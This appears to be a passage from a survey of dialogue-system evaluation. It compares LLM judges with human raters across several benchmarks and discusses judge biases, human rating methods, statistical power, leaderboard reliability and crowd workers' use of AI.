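A reply with a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 gets 1.7, and one with a distance of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1 gets 0.3. The language model sees the small model's output in its prompt and gives its own rating, which the program then multiplies by s_c. A rating of 3 would become 5.1 for the first reply and 0.9 for the second. (The text also describes multiplying by the language model's estimate of how much the small model influenced it, but the final formula omits this factor.)

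The small model did almost as well on its own, so it could account for most of the combined result. Without it, the language models ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model and the prompt, which is still better than any overlap score.

The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. When sorting DailyDialog++ replies into suitable and misleading ones, GPT-4 recognized 97.4% of the misleading replies but only 80.4% of the suitable ones, and GPT-3.5 recognized 59.4% of the suitable ones. The small model was more balanced, at 90.3% and 91.8%. Large language models of that generation were apparently too strict with good replies they did not expect, so judging without a reference reply had not entirely solved the one-to-many problem.

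Zhang and Traum's March 2026 study of persona dialogue provides more favourable evidence. Two human raters and two models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same three replies to each of 20 PersonaChat contexts: the recorded reply, one from LAPDOG, and one from a version of LAPDOG without stories. The people and the models ranked the three sources in the same order. The models' averages were 4.08 for the recorded replies, 2.60 for the version without stories and 2.40 for LAPDOG, each within a quarter of a point of the corresponding human average.

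Human and model ratings correlated only moderately, though Zhang and Traum describe the correlations as very high. They computed the correlations separately for each of the three sources of replies and then averaged them. The averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 for the four pairings of a person with a model, and the average for the two people was 0.44, so the models agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Zhang and Traum found no statistically significant differences between these correlations, but they were unlikely to find any with only 20 contexts. At that sample size, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0 to 0.74.

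### The faults of newer chatbots

Most of the replies in the older rated collections come from systems such as LSTMs and HRED, and the raters often judged fluency and relevance. A judge can do well on these collections by spotting replies with low relevance, which have become rare. Mendonça and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says they are chatting with clients online and is asked what service they provide. The older chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?", which GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for relevance. Replies from Claude 3 and Llama 3 to the same context each got 5 for both relevance and fluency.

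In SODA-EVAL, Mendonça and colleagues counted the faults in 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of conversations written by GPT-3.5. They compared the results with Sarah Finch and colleagues' earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022.

| Fault | SODA | Chatbots from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Irrelevant | 0% | 48% |
| Lacks common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Incoherent | 14% | 15% |
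| Repetitive | 8% | 7% |
| Not fluent | 0% | 1% |

Irrelevance went from the most common fault to almost none, while incoherence stayed about the same. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5, because it wrote both sides of each SODA conversation and never had to respond to an unpredictable partner. Still, the remaining faults are harder to detect, since a judge may only notice a contradiction by comparing a reply with something said several turns earlier.

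GPT-4 did poorly at judging dialogue in a 2024 experiment by Mendonça and colleagues, which used 100 SODA dialogues in which three raters had found no fluency faults. Its Spearman correlation with the raters' overall score was about 0.38 with each of three prompting methods. One of these methods, LLM-Eval, had reached 0.71 on an older collection of conversations with Meena and Mitsuku. With 100 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for 0.38 runs from about 0.2 to 0.54, well below the older result.

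The raters considered 12 of the dialogues incoherent. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4 flagged six dialogues, only two of which were among the 12. In one that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then says, "it's not like we're moving to different countries." The raters gave this dialogue an overall score of 2 and GPT-4 gave it a 5. GPT-4 also marked down a dialogue that the raters had no problem with, in which someone wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented. Its reason was that catalytic converters already exist, which is true, but the raters were judging everyday common sense and not knowledge of car parts.

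However, GPT-4 did much better at rating single replies. For SODA-EVAL, five people rated 100 replies from the same collection, and the Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores and their average rating was 0.73. The raters' own correlations with that average had a mean of 0.75, but the average probably includes their own ratings, which would inflate this figure somewhat. GPT-4 had to list a reply's faults before rating it, and Mendonça and colleagues report that this order worked better in early trials. When the raters were allowed to revise their ratings after seeing GPT-4's list, its correlation rose to 0.82, but the two sets of ratings were no longer independent.

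### DSTC12: small judges and student ratings

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DSTC12, a competition that used real conversations between people and chatbots. In late 2024, undergraduates held 120 conversations with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mistral. They talked for roughly 15 turns about an assigned topic, such as finding an apartment or something silly, then rated the conversation on ten qualities. The organizers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage efficient methods.

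The organizers' baseline, a prompt for Llama-3-8B, beat both teams that entered, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.168. This low figure is inflated because the organizers averaged absolute values, in case some teams had scored a quality in reverse. The baseline's correlations for trust, skill and proactivity were slightly negative, and counting them as negative lowers the average to 0.122.

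The results vary greatly by the quality being rated. For the baseline, the correlation was 0.377 for the overall rating and 0.385 for avoiding repetition, but only 0.065 for empathy and −0.096 for skill. One likely reason is that the students and the model answered different questions. For proactivity, the students judged whether the chatbot moved the conversation along different topics, while the model judged whether it anticipated the user's needs. For curiosity, the students rated how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while the model rated its exploration of the topic. A chatbot that asks thoughtful questions about apartments but none about the student could therefore get a high curiosity rating from the model and a low one from the student.

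All the automatic metrics also favored Mistral, which the students ranked significantly lower. Mendonça and colleagues call this finding strange and think it probably explains why correlations were lower on the test data than on the development data. The judges were mainly versions of Llama and Qwen, so a bias toward their own writing does not obviously explain why they favored Mistral. A developer who had used these judges to choose a chatbot would have been misled.

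### MEDAL: stronger judges, subtle faults

MEDAL tests much stronger judges, including GPT-5 and o3 in its January 2026 version. To create the conversations, Mendonça and colleagues had one language model play a user, with a persona and a small everyday scene, and another play the chatbot. This produced about 36,000 usable dialogues in six languages. GPT-4.1 labelled their faults, and the researchers used these labels to select 600 dialogues, 100 per language, with a balance of faults and overall scores. Annotators trained in linguistics then rated them.

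The judges were good at recognizing dialogues without faults but missed many of the faulty ones. The researchers measured this with F1, calculated from flagged dialogues instead of shared words. The judges came close to human performance on more objective faults, such as false statements, but even the best scored below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense. Accuracy would still be high because these two faults are uncommon. If 30 of the 600 dialogues lacked empathy and a judge flagged 20, nine of them correctly, it would be right about 568 dialogues, or 95%, but its F1 would be only 2 × 9 / (20 + 30), or 0.36.

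In one French dialogue, the user has spilled coffee on a keyboard and the chatbot suggests removing the coffee with a spatula or a bread knife, which the annotator marked as a lapse of common sense. In a Chinese dialogue, the user has just got a driving licence and the chatbot recommends bars and cocktails without warning against drinking and driving. The annotator rated this dialogue 2 and GPT-4.1 rated it 5. The annotator's rating is debatable, because the user had asked for a cocktail recommendation and never mentioned driving to the bar.

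For overall quality, o3 had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.491, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.477. GPT-5 reached 0.470, or 0.460 when it reasoned before answering. The reasoning version did better in three of five pairs of related models and worse in the other two, so reasoning does not reliably improve ratings of overall quality.

These correlations fall short of 1 partly because the annotators disagreed with each other. In the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality averaged about 0.38. If this is roughly the reliability of one annotator, a perfect judge could be expected to correlate at about 0.61 with a single annotator and 0.74 with the average of two. By that standard, o3's 0.49 is respectable but leaves room for improvement.

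The selection of dialogues may also have inflated the judges' results, probably GPT-4.1's most of all. Faults that GPT-4.1 could not detect were less likely to enter the benchmark, so judges might miss even more in a random sample. But all of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

John Mendonça is the first author of MEDAL, the DSTC12 report, SODA-EVAL and the 2024 SODA experiment, so this evidence is less independent than if it came from four separate groups.

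### Why 0.75 can become 0.4

The table gives Spearman correlations for overall quality, together with who rated what.

| Material | Human raters | Judge | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, DailyDialog++ | Three readers | Claude 3 with DRE's small model | 0.703 |
| Single replies, DailyDialog++ | Three readers | Claude 3 alone | 0.622 |
| Single replies, SODA | Five readers | GPT-4 | 0.730 |
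| Whole dialogues, SODA | Three readers | GPT-4 | 0.381 |
| Whole dialogues, DSTC12 | The students who took part | Llama-3-8B | 0.377 |
| Whole dialogues, MEDAL | One or two readers | o3 | 0.475 |

The correlations are lowest for whole conversations with newer chatbots, where a fault may be a single line in an otherwise good exchange. Neither the age of the chatbots nor the use of whole conversations can fully explain this, because GPT-4 did well on single replies from SODA and LLM-Eval reached a correlation of 0.71 on whole conversations with older chatbots.

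The spread of quality also matters a great deal. Suppose a judge's score rises in a straight line with the human rating, apart from random errors that are equally large for good and bad replies. With a correlation r of 0.75, the human ratings account for r², or 56%, of the variation in the judge's scores, and errors account for the other 44%. Now let the same judge score replies whose human ratings have a standard deviation only u times as large. The first part shrinks by u² and the errors stay the same, so the new correlation is

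r_new = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

If the spread shrinks to 40% of its former size, the correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.3 / √0.5275, or about 0.41, even though the judge is no worse. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much narrower the spread is in the newer collections, and the errors may well differ there too. The effect probably explains less of the result in MEDAL, where the researchers deliberately balanced the overall scores.

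Test sets with deliberately bad replies, like DRE's, make it especially easy for a judge to correlate well with human ratings just by separating bad replies from good ones. Suppose half the replies are bad, with an average human rating of 2, and half are good, with an average of 4, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.8. A judge that gives every bad reply 1 point and every good reply 5 will have a correlation of 1 / √1.64, or 0.78, with the human ratings. This is higher than DRE's 0.75, even though the judge can't choose between two good replies.

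Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found the same pattern in real data. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. Participants had answered a survey afterwards about how well the conversation went. The best judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the survey results. When the researchers paired the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, this judge scored the better one higher in 93.6% of pairs, compared with 66.3% of more ordinary pairs. Choosing the longer conversation was right for 83.2% of the clear-cut pairs and 61.3% of the more ordinary ones, so even a crude method looks good when the pairs are clear-cut.

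### The size of the judge and the choice of raters

Larger judges' ratings usually correlate better with human ratings. On the SODA dialogues, Llama-3-8B had a correlation of 0.195 with the overall ratings, about half of GPT-4's. But size alone does not explain the low average in DSTC12, where the same Llama model reached 0.377 for overall quality, as high as GPT-4 on SODA. Lower correlations for the other qualities brought the average down.

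The choice of human raters can make an even larger difference. Narayanan tested this on 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' averages. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, which was 64 times the size, while the average correlation with the crowd workers barely changed, from 0.03 to 0.04.

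Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not random. But the experts' average ratings predicted the crowd workers' averages no better than the judge's ratings did. The two groups evidently valued different things. The experts also followed a different procedure, in which they rated twice and could see one another's first ratings before the second round. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the disagreement. The result may not carry over to dialogue, but it shows that a judge's correlation with human ratings means little unless the reader knows who the raters were.

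The dialogue studies also use different kinds of raters. The MEDAL and SODA raters read a finished transcript, as the judge does. The DSTC12 raters were students who had taken part in the conversation and knew what they had wanted from it, some of which may not be visible in the text. A judge's rating could therefore accurately reflect the transcript and still differ from the student's.

### Length, position, own output and the overall impression

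*MT-Bench* and *Chatbot Arena*, two projects that compare language models, documented several biases in LLM judges early on. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own output.

When a judge compares two conversations side by side, their order can affect its choice. In tests by Züfle and colleagues, two of the four models chose the first conversation about 90% of the time. One of them, Phi-4, chose correctly in exactly half of the clear-cut pairs, but ordered 93.6% of them correctly when it heard and scored each conversation separately. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which reveals the bias but does not make the judge's choices useful.

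A judge's preference for longer conversations can help or hurt its agreement with people, depending on the task. Among the conversations between strangers, longer ones were usually more successful. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI system or a human agent. For these calls, choosing the shorter one matched the human verdict on who had handled the task better 65.0% of the time. None of the judges beat that rule, while individual people matched the verdict of the others 84.2% of the time. In Narayanan's experiment, the judge's scores also correlated with the length of the summaries, but removing the effect of length hardly changed how clearly the scores separated the systems that wrote them.

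*DRE* did not use GPT-4 to rate the PersonaChat replies that GPT-4 had generated, to reduce the risk of a model favoring its own writing. This risk matters for chat research because developers often use the same few models to write conversations and to judge them. Mendonça and colleagues add that a model may overlook its own errors, even when prompted to look for specific faults.

A judge's general impression of a reply can also affect its ratings of every quality. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, asked GPT-4 to rate replies on four skills in a single prompt: taking turns, recognizing the user's intention, connecting ideas and keeping track of what words like "it" refer to. Although these skills are fairly different, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. GPT-4's explanations also overlapped, and those for low turn-taking scores often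 cited a failure to recognize the user's intention.

Rating each quality in a separate prompt may not be enough to make the scores independent. Themis, a model trained to evaluate text, rated four other qualities one at a time, and its scores still correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues point out that the qualities may really have improved together. Their replies came from models of very different sizes, before and after training on conversations, and a garbled reply is bad in every respect. This wide range of quality may make the correlations higher than they would be among good chatbots, as it may for the correlations between judges and people. Until someone repeats the test on good chatbots, it is safer not to treat ten scores from one prompt as ten independent findings.

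Judges also use their scales differently, so a 7 from one model may be worth a 5 from another. Züfle and colleagues propose having each new judge score 32 fixed conversations for which human scores exist. If the judge's scores on these have the mean m and the standard deviation s, and the human scores have the mean M and the standard deviation S, a raw score c becomes

M + (S / s) × (c − m).

The human scores on the 32 conversations have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. Rescaling a judge's scores to match these values turns a raw score of 7 into 0.879 if the judge's mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 1. This makes different judges' scores easier to compare, but it doesn't change how each judge ranks the conversations, so it can't correct a bad ranking.

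### Other tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 tested LLM judges on conversations with a task or a special setting. Agreement with people tended to be higher when the judge only had to decide whether something had happened. *ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark for systems that use software tools during a conversation, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 between judge and people on whether the task succeeded. Kappa was lower, at 0.53, for five aspects of dialogue quality, even though that version of the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

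*MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, splits each judgment into small pass-or-fail questions. The language model judge's kappa with human raters was 0.63, compared with 0.56 between the raters. However, the raters could read the judge's evidence before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Empathy remained difficult for model judges to rate in therapy conversations. In *StoryMI* (2026), the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for how deeply a conversation explored the client's problem and 0.36 for how well it progressed. Correlations were close to zero for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed well on adherence, with a kappa of 0.79, so noise in their ratings can't explain the near-zero correlation on that criterion.

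LLM judges can still be useful for comparing systems. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tested a judge on 360 conversations about programming, 30 for each combination of model and agent program. On coherence, the judge's kappa with human raters was only 0.51, but it put 84.3% of the system pairs in the same order as they did. On naturalness, where kappa was 0.70, it put all the pairs in the same order. Both results cover only pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, so they don't show how well the judge orders closely matched systems.

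The highest correlations come from *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of speech models in conversations with several people. On 100 samples from five systems, the better of two judges, Gemma-4-31B, had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.90 with human ratings. The other, Qwen3.5-27B, had correlations of 0.73 to 0.77 on the three groups of qualities. When Züfle and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B as a judge of conversations between strangers, its correlation was 0.28.

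## Human evaluation: methods, reliability and what it adds

Every correlation reported for a metric or an LLM judge depends on human ratings, which researchers collect in several ways. People may judge single replies, rate a conversation they have just had, choose between two conversations, or mark each fault in a transcript. The methods differ in cost and in the faults they reveal, and they don't always favor the same system.

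### Rating replies and rating conversations

Metrics are usually tested against human ratings of single replies. These ratings are quick to collect, and because every system responds to the same recorded contexts, any difference in scores comes from the replies. But the system never has to continue a conversation that includes its own earlier messages.

Judging a chatbot by single replies can hide serious problems that appear in longer conversations. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) describe choosing chatbots for a larger study. Two of their six candidates produced reasonable single replies, but when students held 30-turn conversations with them, the average ratings were 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5, and the researchers dropped both.

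In the second method, a person chats with a system for a fixed number of turns and then rates the whole conversation, as in the PersonaChat and ConvAI2 evaluations. The rater experiences any repetition or contradiction directly. But raters have different conversations and use the scale differently, which makes the scores noisier. Raters may also give too much weight to the end of the conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had workers judge each chatbot message as it arrived and then rate the conversation. Judgments of later messages generally predicted the final rating better than judgments of earlier ones.

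### Different questions, different winners

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 versions of one PersonaChat chatbot. The versions differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely they followed the partner's last message and how often they asked questions. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered eight questions about the conversation.

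The table shows average scores for five of these questions, on a scale of 1 to 4. For interest in the user, the best score is 3, because 4 means the chatbot asked too much.

| Version | Engaging | Interesting | Human-like | Makes sense | Interest in the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.81 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| Questions in 66% of messages | 3.07 | 2.97 | 2.42 | 3.53 | 2.75 |
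| Questions in 99.5% of messages | 2.84 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 3.52 | 2.94 |
| Rarer words | 2.96 | 3.06 | 2.41 | 3.50 | 2.58 |
| Extra rules against repetition | 3.01 | 2.92 | 2.73 | 3.73 | 2.56 |
| Human | 3.31 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.84 | 2.63 |

Four of the 28 versions rank first on at least one of these questions, so the winner depends on which question a researcher asks. The version with questions in 66% of its messages ranks first on how much people enjoyed the chat, while the version with extra rules against repetition ranks first on whether the partner seemed human.

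Some of these wins are probably due to chance. With 100 ratings per version, the difference between two engagingness scores has a standard error of about 0.13, so a lead of 3.07 over 3.01 is too small to show a real difference. The same two versions differ by 0.31 on human-likeness, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is better evidence, although picking the best of 28 versions tends to exaggerate its lead.

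The large improvement over the basic version is clear. Simpler rules against repetition were enough to raise engagingness from 2.35 to 2.89. The best versions came fairly close to humans on engagingness but stayed well behind on human-likeness, so See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without seeming human.

The results also complicate the theory that the Hugging Face system lost ConvAI2 because it asked too many questions. People in the PersonaChat data ask a question in 28.8% of their messages, but the most engaging version of the chatbot asked questions more than twice as often. Even when almost every message contained a question, only 11.9% of workers said the chatbot asked too many. See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient outside a task that requires them to get to know each other.

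### Choosing between two conversations

Because one person's 3 may be another's 4, Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, replaced the rating with a choice. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect conversations between people and each of two systems.
2. Show a reader one conversation from each system side by side, with the systems' messages in color and the human partners' messages in gray.
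3. Ask which system is better in one respect, without allowing a tie, and ask for a short reason.
4. Repeat this with other readers and other pairs, count the choices, and use a binomial test to check whether the result could be due to chance.

The wording of the question affects how often evaluators agree. Li, Weston and Roller tried 13 wordings on hand-picked pairs in which a human was clearly better than a weak chatbot. Agreement was 69.6% when they asked which speaker was more boring, and 86.7% when workers had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring. With about 20 answers per wording, that gap is three or four workers. For engagingness, they settled on "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which had 87.5% agreement.

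Asking people to choose between two conversations can reveal differences that ratings miss. See and colleagues were surprised that rarer words had hardly raised the ratings for interestingness, so they showed other workers pairs of the same conversations and asked which was more interesting. Three versions of the chatbot with rarer words beat the version with only the simpler rules against repetition in 84.1%, 75.5% and 56.2% of roughly 300 comparisons each. The third had received a slightly lower rating than its opponent, 2.90 against 2.96. The researchers suspect that workers who had just chatted were partly rating how interesting the task was.

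The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. Lost in Conversation clearly beat Hugging Face in the ConvAI2 enjoyment ratings, but when Li, Weston and Roller reused the conversations, readers chose Lost in Conversation only 54% of the time. Readers don't have to answer the system's questions, so they may find its habits less annoying than the participants did.

A cheaper variant uses self-chat, in which a system plays both sides and people only read the results. Most of the PersonaChat systems ranked in the same order as before, but Hugging Face's system performed poorly when it talked to itself. It won 55% of comparisons with the key-value memory network in conversations with people, but only 26% in self-chat. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, used self-chat for some design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

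### Marking faults turn by turn

A developer can't tell from a preference what to fix. For ABC-Eval, Finch and colleagues had raters answer specific yes-or-no questions about every chatbot message in a conversation. The 16 labels include contradicting itself, ignoring the user, violating common sense and lacking empathy, along with some neutral or desirable behaviors such as using facts correctly. Raters first practiced on three prepared conversations, with explanations of their mistakes, and could continue only if they made few errors on the third.

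The score is easy to interpret because it is the share of messages that show the behavior. The four chatbots in the study violated common sense in roughly 15% to 20% of their messages. A 30-turn conversation contains 15 chatbot messages, so at a rate of 15%, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or 91%, if violations occur independently.

Finch and colleagues compared this method with three others on 400 conversations between students and the four chatbots. The last column shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots a typical question or label separated at the 5% significance level, with 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair.

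| Method | Median minutes per conversation | Pairs separated, of six |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the whole conversation | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Choosing between two conversations | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Marking behaviors in each message | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| Rating each message | 19.9 | 3.3 |

The time for marking behaviors covers only the reduced set of labels that the researchers recommend, while the last column averages over all 16. Marking behaviors was the most informative method for many specific qualities. The label for self-contradiction separated five of the six pairs, while ratings of consistency separated two. Several labels, especially those for common sense, empathy, relevance and consistency, also predicted how the students had rated their own conversations. Whether the chatbot used facts correctly made little difference to the students' ratings.

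But marking behaviors takes more than five times as long as rating the whole conversation. A researcher could collect ratings of five conversations in the time it takes to label one, and the table doesn't show which would separate more pairs. Finch and colleagues suggest that rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommend the labels for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

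### Which method detects a difference

Asking readers to choose between two conversations did worst in that comparison of methods, although it had found differences that ratings missed in two earlier studies. The small number of comparisons is probably one reason. If readers really prefer one system 70% of the time, a researcher needs about 47 comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result, but Finch and colleagues had only 32. Each reader also had to remember two long conversations.

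Smith and colleagues found that the best method depends on how the systems differ. They compared a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot with three others they expected to be worse. One was the same model without its 20-token minimum message length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had no final training on dialogue datasets.

Some workers chatted with one chatbot, judging each message and then rating the conversation. Others saw two messages at every turn, one from each chatbot, and the conversation continued with the one they chose. A third group read pairs of whole conversations. The table shows how often people chose the main version as the chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. For the two rating methods, it shows how often a randomly drawn score for the main version was higher than one for its opponent.

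| Method | Against shorter messages | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judgment of each message | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating of the conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Workers can easily see the difference in length when two conversations are side by side, but they can easily overlook it when they see only one. The chatbot without dialogue training often gave replies that didn't fit the context. Smith and colleagues think this was most noticeable to someone in the middle of a conversation who could see a better reply next to it. None of the methods showed a clear advantage over the smaller model.

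A higher percentage does not necessarily mean a more accurate method, because the researchers were relying only on their own expectation that the main version was better. The 93% also comes from treating the chatbot that won more turns as the winner of the whole conversation. For individual turns after the first, the figure was 82%.

The results also varied over time. Smith and colleagues calculated the win rate for each 45-minute block of work. Its standard deviation across these blocks was 14 to 16 percentage points for conversation ratings but only 6 to 9 points for choices between self-chats. Scores for single chatbots also depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were available, so the researchers collected ratings for all four chatbots at the same time. A system with an average rating of 4.1 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one rated 3.9 in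 another.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Many human evaluations are too small to detect the differences they report. In the 2018 PersonaChat evaluation, the key-value memory network had an average fluency of 3.81 without a persona and 3.97 with one. The standard deviations were 1.14 and 0.94, and each version had 100 conversations. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.14²/100 + 0.94²/100) = 0.148.

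The difference of 0.16 is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The persona may have improved fluency, left it unchanged or slightly reduced it.

Suppose the true difference really is 0.16. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the number of conversations per system has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.14² + 0.94²) / 0.16² ≈ 670,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. That is 1,340 conversations in total, or about 156 hours of work if each takes seven minutes. With the original 100 per system, the chance of a significant result was only about 19%.

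The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many conversations. By the same formula, 100 conversations per system are enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 1, which agrees with the calculation Finch and colleagues give for their own study.

Asking readers to choose between two conversations saves work only if seeing both makes their judgments less noisy, for example because it no longer matters how strict each reader is. If their impressions were as noisy as these fluency ratings, the better system would win about 54% of comparisons, and it would take roughly 1,050 comparisons to establish that it is better.

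### Repeating the whole evaluation

The most direct way to test an evaluation's reliability is to run it twice. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) did this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* with ten systems, consisting of five models, each with and without a persona. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose a topic, sent a system at least ten messages and then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot was repetitive.

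Each worker was assigned six conversations, one of them with a deliberately bad chatbot that replied with random lines from the training data, with some of the words replaced. The researchers discarded everyone whose scores for this chatbot were not significantly lower than for the others. In the two runs, 30.5% and 44.0% of the workers failed. This check catches people who give everything a high score, without requiring workers to agree with one another.

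The researchers then subtracted each worker's average from their scores and divided by that worker's standard deviation. If one worker averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from the first and a 60 from the second both become 1.

The overall scores of the ten systems in the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969. With ten systems, the 95% interval is about 0.87 to 0.99, so the ranking is repeatable. Ratings of individual qualities were also consistent, except for how robotic the chatbot seemed, which had a correlation of 0.646. The overall scores from the first run had a correlation of 0.984 with those from a third run, in which the researchers set the topic.

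These ten systems differed a great deal, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When Ji and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a significant difference at the 5% level, the two runs agreed on only 82% of pairs, even though each run had more than 800 usable conversations.

Because the ratings are repeatable, they are also good for testing automatic metrics. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.883 with the overall human scores, ROUGE-L −0.799 and USR −0.230. People preferred systems that select an existing human message to systems that generate their own. The selected messages probably share fewer words with the recorded reply than the common phrases that the other systems generate, which would explain BLEU's strong negative correlation. Four of the five models had higher overall scores without a persona, a pattern also seen for engagingness in the original PersonaChat evaluation.

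### Voting on a large scale

Public voting sites collect far more judgments than any of these studies. On Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a user writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score ξ such that

P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B).

If system A scores 1.0 and system B scores 0.6, A should win about 60% of their comparisons. The scores can rank two systems that have rarely been compared directly, provided that both have been compared with others.

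With so many votes, random error is much smaller, but voters choose their own prompts and companies choose which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes several criticisms of LMArena, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarizes. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. LMArena also showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data. LMArena disputes some of this criticism.

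The formula assumes that the odds between two systems depend only on their scores, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that this can misstate how often one version of a model beats another. Narrow leads are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which model comes first, including on a site for multi-turn dialogue. Dishonest voters and developers can manipulate rankings too. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that manipulation could improve the rank of nearly every model they tested.

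Most votes also concern answers to a user's request, so a high rank is only indirect evidence that people would enjoy a long, casual conversation with the model.

### Raters who use AI

Researchers can no longer assume that a crowd worker's answer comes from the worker. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 100 researchers described collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of these researchers, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. The most common clues were a typical AI style and unusually fast work, neither of which is proof. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

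Estimates of how often this happens vary widely and appear to depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms with about 50 people on each, and its checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions on Prolific and concluded that AI help was rare.

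The PersonaChat, ConvAI2 and ACUTE-Eval studies predate ChatGPT, so this problem does not affect them. Repeating them on Mechanical Turk today would be risky. The check that Ji and colleagues used would not help much, because a language model can easily recognize a chatbot that talks nonsense.

AI-written ratings would also make LLM judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.4 with real human ratings, but a fifth of the supposedly human ratings are copies of the judge's scores. If both kinds of rating have the same average and spread, the measured correlation rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52.

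### The case for human raters

For some qualities, human judgment is what researchers want to measure. An LLM judge can only predict whether people enjoy talking to a chatbot, for example. But whether a chatbot contradicted itself is mostly a matter of fact, and an LLM judge could detect a contradiction that several human readers missed.

Even people's reports of their own experience can mislead. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 workers saw different advertising for a chatbot before using it, and their ratings reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. This is a reason to hide each system's name and description from raters, as most of the studies above did.

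People also need to check the automatic metrics and recheck them on new systems. In DSTC12, for example, all the automatic metrics favored a chatbot that the student evaluators had ranked low.

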